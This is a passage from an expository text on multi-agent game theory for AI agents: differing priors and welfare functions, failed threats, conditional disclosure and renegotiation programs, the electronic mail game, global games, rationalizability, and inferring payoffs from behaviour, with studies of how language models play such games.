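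$$V_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)\le V_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\le V_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\quad\text{for all }\sigma_1',\sigma_2'.$$

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, introduced the requirement that the algorithms themselves be in equilibrium, and also required them to reach their target payoff reasonably quickly. They proved that such equilibria exist in repeated games where the players observe each other perfectly, but don't always exist when observation is imperfect.

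Principals with different goals might first agree on a *welfare function*, which scores an outcome for all of them together, and then deploy agents that maximise it. Clifton and Riché built such an agent, called learning tit-for-tat. It trains one policy to maximise the sum of both agents' payoffs and another to minimise its partner's payoff. It follows the first policy until a statistical test indicates that the partner is not learning to maximise the sum, then punishes the partner by following the second for one episode. Two copies of the agent reached the best joint payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins. But the copies shared a welfare function and a way of learning. An agent built in good faith around a different idea of fairness could fail the test and be punished as if it were cheating.

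### Rival ideas of fairness

Clifton's example is the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or stands firm. Each does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. In his asymmetric version, player 1 can guarantee itself at most −1.5 per round, and player 2 can guarantee itself at most −1. If the players repeat the game forever, results known as folk theorems imply that any achievable pair of average payoffs at or above these levels can result from a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves, and each threatens a long punishment if the other departs from it.

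This leaves many equilibria, and one way to choose among them is to use a welfare function. Clifton and Riché mention three common ones. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs, and the egalitarian function counts only the lower payoff. The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over a baseline, such as the payoff each could guarantee itself. To see how much these functions differ, suppose that if player 1 stands firm and player 2 yields, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 stands firm and player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 1. If both yield, each gets 0, and if both stand firm, each gets −10.

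| Welfare function | How often player 2 yields (player 1 yields otherwise) | Average payoff to player 1 | Average payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | always | 4 | −1 |
| Nash | half the time | 1.25 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The Nash function recommends taking turns here, which Clifton describes as an intuitively fair solution. If player 1's developer chooses the Nash function and player 2's developer chooses the egalitarian one, player 1's agent stands firm in half of the rounds and player 2's agent in two thirds, so both must stand firm in at least a sixth. Even if they clash no more often than that, player 1 averages about −1.1 and player 2 averages −1.5, which is worse than player 2 would have done by always yielding. These averages exclude any further losses once either agent starts to punish what it takes to be cheating.

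Agreeing on a welfare function would fix this example, but several sets of agents may maximise the same function. Two teams could each train agents to be fair among themselves, yet agents from different teams could still fail when paired. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls failures between agents with the same objectives *miscoordination*. It predicts that these failures will become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but warns that greater capability may worsen conflicts between agents whose objectives differ.

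### A threat that fails

Different priors can be especially harmful when one agent threatens another. Suppose a threatener demands something from a target. The target loses 20 if it gives in, or 100 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Some threateners have committed to carrying out their threats, and others are bluffing and will do nothing if the target refuses. The target can't tell which kind it faces.

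Let $q$ be the probability that the target assigns to the threatener being committed. The target expects to lose $100q$ by refusing, so it gives in only if $100q > 20$, or $q > 0.2$.

Suppose the share of committed threateners is 0.3 under the threatener's prior and 0.1 under the target's. The threatener knows whether it is committed itself, so it needs its prior only to predict the target's response. If it assumes that the target has the same prior, it expects the target to give in and lose 20 rather than refuse and face an expected loss of 30, so it makes the threat. But under the target's own prior, the expected loss from refusing is only 10, so the target refuses. If the threatener is committed, it then carries out the threat. The target loses 100, and the threatener gets nothing and bears any loss from carrying out the threat.

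A shared prior, known to both, would prevent this. If both used 0.3, the target would give in. If both used 0.1, a committed threatener would foresee the refusal and not make a threat it would have to carry out. The size of the disagreement matters less than which side of 0.2 each figure falls on, so 0.21 and 0.19 would have the same result as 0.3 and 0.1. The opposite disagreement is harmless, because a threatener that used 0.1 would make no threat, even if the target used 0.3 and would have given in.

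Different priors are also harmless if the threatener knows the target's prior. A threatener with a prior of 0.3 that knew the target's was 0.1 would expect the target to refuse. The failure therefore requires a mistaken second-order belief, like those that made two assurance types defect in the cooperation game. Clifton also attributes the danger to incorrect beliefs about others' priors, and compares it to misperception between states.

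The calculation assumes that hearing the threat does not change the target's estimate. That is right only if bluffers make the threat as often as committed threateners do. In general, let $b$ be the probability that an uncommitted threatener bluffs, and suppose that committed ones always threaten. After hearing the threat, the target should update its prior $q$ to

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,b}.$$

If all uncommitted threateners bluff, $b = 1$ and the estimate stays at $q$. If none of them bluff, $b = 0$ and the estimate rises to 1, so the target gives in whatever its prior was. With $q = 0.1$, the target refuses only if it thinks uncommitted threateners bluff more than about 44% of the time. Frequent bluffing is plausible if a failed bluff has no consequences for the bluffer, but less so if the bluffer loses its reputation.

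A careful target might also be surprised to receive the threat, because a committed threatener would have kept quiet if everyone used 0.1. The target could conclude that the threatener is bluffing or has a different prior. Concluding that the priors differ would not settle what to do, because a threatener that believes 0.3 has a reason to make the threat whether or not it is committed. It would help only if the target thought the threatener had good grounds for its 0.3 and raised its own estimate.

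### Priors as a design choice

People don't normally choose what to believe, but Clifton argues that asking agents to coordinate on a prior can make sense because several priors may be reasonable. This is especially so for an agent with limited computing power whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Evidence is also scarce, because agents find it hard to learn each other's private information by observation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a paper on the theory of misaligned agents, similarly treats a prior supplied by designers as a component of the agent's algorithm. It therefore argues that an evaluation should cover the prior too, instead of judging the agent's choices relative to it.

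But principals who can choose priors can choose them strategically. In the threat example, a target's principal wants its agent to have a figure below 0.2 and wants every threatener to know this, because then nobody would threaten the agent. A threatener's principal wants targets to have figures above 0.2. Both principals want to avoid a threat that fails, but they disagree about which shared prior would be best.

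### Is the real problem not knowing the partner?

In the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with Clifton that the problems were hard but preferred to describe them differently. In Shah's description, an agent's best action depends strongly on who its partner is, the agent may not know this well, and it can do arbitrarily badly if it is wrong. In a comment on Clifton's post, Shah said that selecting a prior or an equilibrium was a special case of not knowing everything about the other player. He worried that talk of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that rely on agents being optimal, which real agents are not. He also found it strange to start with a heuristic, such as an agreed welfare function, and then assume that everyone plays optimally.

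Clifton replied that the principals could, in theory, ensure their agents knew who their partners were by coordinating on the parameters that matter for the game. Shah answered that principals who could coordinate so completely might as well deploy a single agent. Another participant said there can be good reasons to have many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure. Principals may also be able to agree on a few things in advance, the participant added, without being able to discuss every situation in which their agents will meet. Clifton said he knew of no good definition of optimality that did not depend on what the other players do, which is why someone has to select an equilibrium. He thought the formal treatment was useful partly because it showed that Bayesian reasoning doesn't solve the problem.

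Clifton's description leads to a design in which the principals try to give their agents the same prior, and Shah's leads to one in which each agent allows for having misjudged its partner. Suppose that the threatener would gain 20 if the target gave in and would lose 60 by carrying out the threat. A committed threatener that is unsure of the target's prior, and thinks the target will give in with probability $r$, should make the threat only if $20r > 60(1-r)$, or $r > 0.75$. Doubt about the target's prior would stop some threats that would have failed, though not those of a threatener that is confident and wrong. An agent can be cautious in this way without any agreement between principals, so the approach is useful where the principals have failed to coordinate or never tried.

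Shah went further in a draft of his opinion. He wrote that two agents cannot both have well-specified Bayesian beliefs about each other, because A's belief about B would include B's belief about A, and A would end up with a belief about itself. Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, objected that such beliefs are well defined as long as the agents share a set of possible worlds, where each world specifies every agent's memory and the state of everything else. Each agent can assign its own probabilities to those worlds, and what A thinks B thinks about A follows from these probabilities. The set of models in an II-MAID works in the same way. Shah left the passage out of the published newsletter.

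Clifton agreed that the regress was not the problem. He said that standard game theory avoids it by specifying a common prior, but someone has to choose that prior. Dennis's point lets us state precisely that one agent assigns a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.1, but it doesn't make them agree. The agents may not share a set of possible worlds either. Clifton noted that they might model their interaction as different games, as in a hypergame.

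### Agreeing on a rule for credences

One remedy is for the principals to agree on a prior before they deploy their agents. Most simply, each could report its credence, the probability it honestly assigns, and both agents could use the average. But the principals have reasons to misreport. Suppose one principal expects its agent to make threats and the other expects its agent to receive them. If they honestly report 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.2. If the first instead reports anything above 0.4, the average will be above 0.2 even if the second reports zero. The agents would then share a prior and no threat would fail, but only because targets would always give in. If the second principal foresaw this, it would have no reason to accept the procedure.

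The principals could instead agree on a rule for calculating the credence from shared data before either knows what the data will show. The rule might start with both possibilities equally likely and update on a public record of what happened when targets refused. If threateners had carried out $k$ of $n$ refused threats, a standard version of this rule gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If they had carried out one of three, both agents would use 0.4, whatever their developers privately thought.

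The agreement has to cover the prior as well as the data. An agent that started as if it had already seen one carried-out threat and nine empty ones would calculate $2/13$, or about 0.15, from the same record, and would refuse where the first agent gave in. A long record would bring the two estimates closer together, but principals who expect a short one still have reason to bargain over the prior.

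They would also have to agree on who supplies the data. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that publicly commits to running one experiment, but can then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender could gain by choosing which results to show, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than it would if it could commit not to choose. Applied to a shared record of threats, this suggests that a developer able to hide inconvenient cases could harm itself as well as the other side, and that both might benefit from a record neither can edit.

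Data may also fail to settle the question. Clifton points out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that when several models fit what agents have seen, they can form mistaken beliefs about one another, such as thinking that a serious threat is a bluff. A committed threatener and a bluffer behave identically until someone refuses. If every target in the record gave in, the record contains no evidence about how many threateners were committed, and the rule would return the prior it started from.

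### Disclosing private information on conditions

Agents that share a prior can still end up in conflict. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example of this in which country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and the two countries go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, but country 1 doesn't. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong country 2 would accept, so they fight if country 2 is strong.

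Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover its weak point, which could be in either of two places. Country 1 would lose more from a surprise attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it won't attack while both are equally likely, but it would if it knew the location. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though proof was available.

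DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side disclose its information only on certain conditions. Before play, each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other players' devices. Country 2's device would open its bases only to a device that was already bound to offer the agreed division and not to attack. It would disclose nothing to any other device and would punish the other side.

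They proved a folk theorem for such games. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and every type of every player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others jointly punished it. The punished player must not learn the others' types, so the devices disclose information to each other but not to a player that deviates. Without verifiable disclosure, the players would also need a reason not to lie about their types, and in some bargaining problems no efficient outcome gives them such a reason.

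The devices in the theorem cooperate only with exact devices specified in advance, which would be a poor design for agents from different developers. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program that responds to the other program's behavior. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it discloses its information and cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates if that program would disclose and cooperate too. The unconditional cases stop the two programs from simulating each other forever, but they also let a program that cheats gain up to $(1-\epsilon)^{-2}-1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

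The theorem requires that players can prove their types, that their devices can condition on each other, and that they share a random signal. The players also have a common prior, so the theorem cannot fully solve the prior selection problem. Two agents' estimates of each other's types no longer matter once they have disclosed those types, but the estimates do affect whether each agent takes part. Each compares the agreed outcome with the punishment, averaged over the types it thinks the other might have, so principals with different priors could disagree about whether a given deal is worth joining. The principals would also have to choose among the many outcomes the theorem allows, which is the equilibrium selection problem again.

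In the threat example, a committed threatener that could prove its commitment would do so, and the target would give in, losing 20 instead of 100. The difference between 0.3 and 0.1 would no longer matter. But this ability to disclose would hurt a target known to use 0.1, which would otherwise receive no threats from committed agents and would now have to give in to all of them. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that being able to reveal evidence can also hurt the sender, which in some equilibria does worse than it would if it could reveal nothing.

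Conditional commitment also faces practical obstacles. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it requires agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different developers' versions may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise the similar problems that an agent has to show that the code it shares is the code it runs, and that the code may reveal the information it was meant to protect. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where the copies can read each other and report only what the devices decide. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, so developers would probably have to work together before their agents could check each other's commitments.

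### Renegotiating without shared beliefs

Agents may be able to limit the damage without agreeing on what to believe. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes only that each player chooses the best program according to its own beliefs about the other's program, which may be wrong. In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get nothing. Each principal thinks the other's assistant will probably give way, so each tells its own to insist on its favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

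A *renegotiation program* first computes what would happen if both assistants followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful, and both programs name the same outcome that is at least as good for each side, they switch to it. Here they could switch to slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, whatever else the players believe, each is willing to use some program of this kind if it is certain that the other side won't punish it for being open to renegotiation. Without that certainty, a player might refuse to renegotiate to protect its bargaining position.

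The programs still have to name the same outcome, so the original disagreement could return. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both players at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this guarantee is 1 each, although tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give them 2 each on average. In the Chicken game with illustrative payoffs, the guarantee is −1.5 for player 1 and −1 for player 2, which is far better than −10 but no better than either could have guaranteed by always yielding. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that the method cannot guarantee more than this when the players' interests conflict.

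The players know each other's payoffs and disagree only about what the other's program will do. In the threat example, the target is also unsure whether the threatener is committed. If programs could read each other's code, the target could check, but the threatener's principal would have to reveal its program's code.

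## How much predictions depend on beliefs about beliefs

Agents that cannot read each other's code can still send messages. If A tells B what it wants, B confirms, and A confirms the confirmation, each reply brings them closer to common knowledge. However many replies arrive, a forecast that assumes common knowledge because the remaining doubt seems negligible can still be wrong. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with an example called the electronic mail game.

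### The electronic mail game

In a slightly simplified version of the game, A and B each decide whether to invest in a joint project, which is good with probability 0.49 and bad with probability 0.51. An agent that stays out gets 0. Investing in a bad project loses 2. Investing in a good one gains 1 if the other agent also invests and loses 2 otherwise. An agent that knows the project is good should therefore invest only if it believes the other agent is more than 2/3 likely to invest.

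Only A learns whether the project is good. If it is, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically replies, A's computer confirms the reply, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent can see how many messages its own computer has sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the proof in *Rubinstein's Proof*, and the same reasoning works here:

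1. If the project is bad, A knows it and stays out.
2. If B has received nothing, either the project is bad (probability 0.51) or it is good and A's message got lost ($0.49 \times 0.1 = 0.049$). B gives a probability of about 0.91 to the project being bad, so it stays out.
3. Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the reply got lost ($0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$). A gives probability $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.53$ to its message having been lost, in which case B stays out, by step 2. The chance that B invests is at most 0.47, so A stays out.
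4. Suppose B has sent one reply and heard nothing more. It gives the same 0.53 to its reply having been lost, in which case A stays out, by step 3. So B stays out too.

The same argument applies to every number of messages, so the agents never invest, even though nine messages arrive on average when the project is good. After nine messages, both agents know the project is good, know that the other knows, and so on for several more orders.

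A more reliable network would not help, because with a loss rate of $\epsilon$, a sender that gets no reply gives probability $1/(2-\epsilon)$ to its last message having been lost. That is more than one half even if only one message in a million is lost. The stakes do matter, though. If investing alone lost only 0.8, A could find it worthwhile to invest at step 3, and the argument would stop there.

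An assurance type in the cooperation game has these stakes, because by cooperating instead of defecting it gains 1 if the other agent cooperates and loses 2 otherwise. If B would think A was probably an exploiting type unless told otherwise, and A could tell B that it was an assurance type only by unreliable mail, the two would never cooperate.

Computer scientists knew a stricter version of the problem, in which the agents insist on certainty. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, discusses two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by a messenger who may not get through. If $k+1$ delivered messages were enough for an attack, the sender of the last one would have to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals must attack together, $k$ messages would then have been enough. Repeating the step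 leads to an attack without any messages, which the generals would never risk, so no number of messages is enough. Rubinstein's agents also fail to coordinate, even though they accept risks if the odds are good enough.

The result does not depend much on the details of email. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic timing and to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) proves a related result for agents that each observe only the nearby part of a network. As they see further, their own information becomes arbitrarily precise, but coordination can still fail. Distance along a bottleneck in the network plays the same role as the number of messages in the mail game.

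### One announcement instead of many replies

*Common p-belief* is a better measure of how close agents are to common knowledge than the number of confirmations. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it at least probability $p$, everyone gives at least probability $p$ to everyone believing it this strongly, and so on without end. In the mail game, it is never common p-belief that the project is good for any $p$ above 0.47, because whoever sent the last message thinks that message is more likely than not to have been lost.

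Suppose instead that a good project triggers one announcement, which each agent has a separate 0.9 chance of hearing. An agent that hears it believes there is a 0.9 chance that the other heard it too. If each plans to invest after hearing it, investing has an expected payoff of $0.9 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$, so the plan is an equilibrium. One unreliable announcement helps these agents more than any number of replies, because their doubts about each other no longer form a chain.

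### Agents that stop reasoning early

The argument against investing has about as many steps as there are messages, so an agent that reasons only a few steps may not reach its conclusion. Suppose a level-0 agent invests as soon as it knows that the project is good. If A is level-1, it waits for a reply to be confident that B knows. If B is level-2, it waits for a second message to be confident that its reply arrived. Each further level adds one to the number of messages that must arrive before both agents invest. Two level-3 agents need four messages, which arrive about 66% of the time if the project is good. Another 7% of the time, exactly three arrive and B invests alone. B still averages about 0.5 when the project is good, while agents that reason without limit get nothing.

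As in the cooperation game, this depends on what level 0 does. If it tossed a coin, no higher level would ever invest.

Some evidence suggests that language models don't carry such arguments through. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters play a repeated game in which each player does best by contributing nothing to a shared pot. In theory, players should contribute nothing in a known last round, therefore nothing in the round before, and so on back to the start. The models did not cut their contributions even in a round described as the last.

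Stronger models differ in whether they take even the first step. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round of ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through nine rounds and never in the tenth, as if it had taken only the first step. But Affonso interprets this as building a reputation, which a player that reasoned much further might also do, so we can't tell from this behaviour how far the model reasoned.

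### Small doubts about payoffs

In the mail game, the worse outcome results because one kind of agent, an A that knows the project is bad, is sure to stay out, and this leads every other kind to stay out too. *Global games* add a second kind of agent that is sure to take the joint action. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player sees them with a small private error.

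Suppose two assurance types play the cooperation game on a platform that charges a fine $\theta$ for defecting (a negative fine is a bonus). Cooperating is better than defecting by $1+\theta$ if the other agent cooperates, and by $\theta-2$ if the other defects. If the fine is above 2, an agent should always cooperate, and if it is below −1, an agent should always defect. In between, an agent should match what it expects the other to do, so if the fine is common knowledge, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

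Now let each agent see $\theta$ with a small error, and suppose that all fines in a wide range were equally likely beforehand. Whatever an agent's estimate, the other agent's is equally likely to be higher or lower. An agent that estimates −1 thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will defect, because the other's estimate may be lower still. Cooperating is then worse by at least 1.5 on average, so this agent defects too, and so do agents with slightly higher estimates. By the same reasoning, agents that estimate 2 or slightly less cooperate. The two regions grow until they meet where

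$$\tfrac12(1+\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-2)=0,\qquad\text{so } \theta=\tfrac12 .$$

Agents cooperate if their estimate of the fine is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. In the original game the fine is 0, so two assurance types with private estimates near 0 both defect, however small their errors are. Only common knowledge of the fine would restore the cooperative equilibrium.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proves a general version for two players with two actions each. As the errors shrink to zero, eliminating dominated strategies step by step leaves only the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. An assurance type needs at least a 2/3 chance that its partner will cooperate before it does so itself, so its risk-dominant action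 is to defect.

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, shows that a single outcome still survives in games with more players and actions, provided each player's incentive to choose a higher action rises with the others' actions. But which outcome survives may depend on the shape of the errors' distribution.

The method also relies on a common prior. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) points out that beliefs derived from a common prior have a very special structure, which can hide the effects of higher-order beliefs. In the example, the prior implies even odds that the other agent's estimate is higher. If each agent instead thought there was a 0.8 chance that the other had seen a higher fine, the cutoff would fall from 0.5 to −0.4, and two assurance types would cooperate with no fine. No common prior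 would allow both agents to think this at every estimate, but agents from different developers might hold such beliefs.

### Global games with AI players

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek R1 in a global game. Thirty separate copies of the model played investors who chose whether to leave a fund or stay in it. Staying paid more if the fund's investments were strong, and less if many others left. The strength of the investments was measured from 0 to 1. Leaving was best below 0.5 and staying was best above 0.77, whatever the others did. In between, everyone leaving and everyone staying were both equilibria.

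When every investor saw the true strength, the copies did what theory predicts outside the middle range but disagreed inside it, although their prompts were identical. At 0.55, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave and some assumed even odds. When each saw a private, slightly wrong figure instead, all 30 concluded that the others would leave below some cutoff. They switched between staying and leaving near the cutoff of about 0.57 given by the model's formula. Removing common knowledge of the strength made the copies easier to predict, as the theory implies.

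But some copies explicitly recognised the problem as a global game, so they may have applied a textbook solution. Anand and colleagues think the disagreement in the first condition is evidence against mere recall, but the copies could still have recalled the solution in the second. All the investors were also copies of one model, which made it easier for them to settle on the same method. Using agents from several developers would be a harder test.

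Anand and colleagues also trained simple trial-and-error learners on the game. When the learners could see the true strength, they settled on a cutoff of about 0.56, which is the best choice if everyone else acts at random. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) cites laboratory work in which people playing a similar game also used cutoffs that differed from those the theory predicts.

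Models may also do worse when others' choices matter more. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5 decide whether to join a public project that became more valuable as more of them joined. With no history to learn from, turnout typically missed the game's only equilibrium by about 7 agents when each participant added little to the others' payoffs, and by about 14 when each added three times as much. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing such errors directly, because the two versions used different prices.

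### Doubts that can support any reasonable action

Forecasters often narrow their predictions by assuming that agents play an equilibrium, or a particularly plausible one. Without such assumptions, the prediction is the set of *rationalizable* actions, which is found by elimination. The first round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about what others will do. Each later round removes every action that is not a best response once the others are limited to the remaining actions, until no more can be removed. In the cooperation game, the first round removes cooperation for exploiting types. If everyone knows that half of all agents are assurance types, the next round removes cooperation for assurance types too, since they can expect others to cooperate at most half the time. If the share is 0.9, both actions remain rationalizable for assurance types.

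Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that for any rationalizable action of any type, a suitable small change in that type's beliefs makes the action the only rationalizable one. A change counts as small if it barely alters beliefs up to some high order, even if it completely alters beliefs above that order. The action remains the only rationalizable one after further small changes.

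Suppose that A and B are assurance types, and that their beliefs agree with this up to the fiftieth order. At the next order, the chain of "A believes that B believes" ends with an agent that faces a fine above 2 and so would cooperate. The agent one step up the chain is almost sure of this, so it cooperates too. The same reasoning applies at each step up to A, whose only rationalizable action is now to cooperate. If the chain ended with an exploiting type instead, A could only defect. A forecaster who measured the first fifty orders of A's beliefs perfectly could not tell the two cases apart.

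Weinstein and Yildiz concluded that adding an assumption never yields a new robust prediction. A prediction holds up when a forecaster is slightly wrong about agents' beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy.

The theorem requires a *richness condition*, which says that every action must be dominant (best whatever the others do) under some possible payoffs. Penta (2013) objects that this means dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. In the cooperation game without fines, cooperating is not dominant for either type. If everyone knows that only these two types exist, a chain can end with an exploiting type but not with an agent certain to cooperate. High-order doubts could then force A to defect, but this kind of chain could not force it to cooperate.

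That defence is harder to make in repeated games. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz showed that a small change in beliefs can make almost any outcome of an infinitely repeated game the only rationalizable one, provided the outcome is feasible and gives each agent at least what it could guarantee itself. This holds even if the agents must still believe that the payoff structure is common knowledge.

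The theorem shows that the troublesome beliefs exist, but not that any agent is likely to hold them. Agents also may not reason deeply enough to form them, and an agent that never forms a fifty-first-order belief has none for anyone to change. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, showed that if agents allow even a slight possibility that someone's reasoning stops at a finite depth, several actions can remain rationalizable under all nearby beliefs. For forecasting AI agents, the practical lesson may just be to check how deeply the agents reason when a prediction depends on beliefs too remote to measure.

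### Predictions that need fewer beliefs

Some predictions depend less on what agents believe. The table compares four methods in the original cooperation game, for two known shares of assurance types.

| Method | What it assumes about beliefs | Assurance type when the share is 0.5 | Assurance type when the share is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies | nothing about other agents | either action | either action |
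| Ex post equilibrium | each agent expects the others to follow their strategies | defects | defects |
| Rationalizability | the share and everyone's rationality are common knowledge | defects | either action |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | a common prior over payoffs, with any extra information | cooperates 0–75% of the time | cooperates 0–100% of the time |

Defecting is always best for an exploiting type, so dominance predicts what it will do, but not what an assurance type will do. An *ex post equilibrium* is a set of strategies that nobody would regret after learning everyone's type. Universal defection is the only one here, because if assurance types cooperated, one that met an exploiting type would wish it had defected. This gives a single prediction without an estimate of the share of each type, but only by excluding every equilibrium with cooperation.

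A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* allows for information the forecaster doesn't know about. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, showed that it covers every outcome that could arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the players had the information the forecaster knows about and possibly more. One can picture a mediator that sees all the types and privately recommends an action to each agent. Let $\sigma(a\mid t)$ be the probability that it recommends the actions $a$ when the types are $t$. Following the recommendation $a_i$ must be at least as good as switching to any other action $a_i'$:

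$$\sum_{t_{-i},\,a_{-i}}P(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid t)\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i};t_i)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i};t_i)\big]\ge 0 .$$

When the share of assurance types is 0.5, the mediator can recommend cooperation to an assurance type every time its partner is also one, and half the time when its partner is an exploiting type. An agent told to cooperate then faces a cooperator with probability $0.5/0.75 = 2/3$, just enough to make it willing to cooperate. An assurance type therefore cooperates 75% of the time, as shown in the table, and no extra information could raise that rate. Knowing more about the agents' information can narrow the range of predictions, as Bergemann and Morris showed in an earlier version of the paper. For example, if each agent is known to see the other's type, an assurance type cooperates at most half the time.

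This range holds whatever hidden signals the agents have, but it can fail if their priors differ. It would not cover the case where the threatener puts the share of committed threateners at 0.3 and the target puts it at 0.1. In general, a forecaster who assumes more about beliefs gets a sharper prediction that can fail in more ways, while one who assumes less may be unable to rule anything out.

A designer who can change the payoffs can sometimes avoid this trade-off. If the fine for defecting is above 2, cooperation is dominant for both types, so each agent needs to know only its own payoffs. If the fine is between 1 and 2, an exploiting type prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Universal cooperation then becomes an ex post equilibrium, but universal defection remains one too. With a fine of 1.5, an exploiting type cooperates if it believes the other agent will cooperate with a probability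 above 1/2, and an assurance type cooperates if that probability is above 1/6.

The platform also has to detect defection, such as a padded delivery date. If it catches half of all cases, the fine must be above 4 to have the same effect, and an agent that thinks the platform catches fewer than half may still defect.

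## Inferring another agent's payoffs from its behaviour

A platform that fines defection has to know roughly what agents gain by defecting, and an agent deciding whether to trust its partner in a new game needs similar information. If nobody discloses the payoffs, both have to infer them from what the agents do. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, searches for payoffs that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns high payoffs. *Inverse game theory* extends this to several agents that each respond to what they expect the others to do.

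### Choosing payoffs that fit

The obvious method is to look for payoffs that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) point out two problems with this in *Computational Rationalization*. Payoffs of zero for every outcome make all behaviour optimal, so they always fit. Once such trivial answers are excluded, no payoffs may fit, because real agents make mistakes.

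Most methods therefore allow for errors, usually by assuming *softmax* choice. Let $U(a)$ be the payoff an agent expects from action $a$, given its beliefs about the others. It then chooses $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a')}} .$$

The number $\beta$ is the agent's *precision*, or rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always taking the action with the highest expected payoff. In between, the more expected payoff a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. For each candidate set of payoffs, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices, and it prefers the candidates that make those choices most likely. Researchers often limit the candidates by treating a payoff as a weighted sum of known features, such as the money each agent earns, so that only the weights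 are unknown.

The observer also needs the agent's beliefs to calculate $U(a)$. Inverse game theory methods usually get these by assuming an equilibrium, in which each agent's beliefs match what the others actually do. When the agents choose by softmax, this is called a *quantal response equilibrium*.

Waugh and colleagues assume less. They use *regret*, the amount an agent could have gained by a systematic change, such as defecting whenever it would have cooperated. Their method predicts behaviour with no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights on the features. Many predictions meet this condition, so the method picks the most random one. It can also predict play in a new game with the same features, without first choosing one set of payoffs.

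### Explaining a 70% cooperation rate

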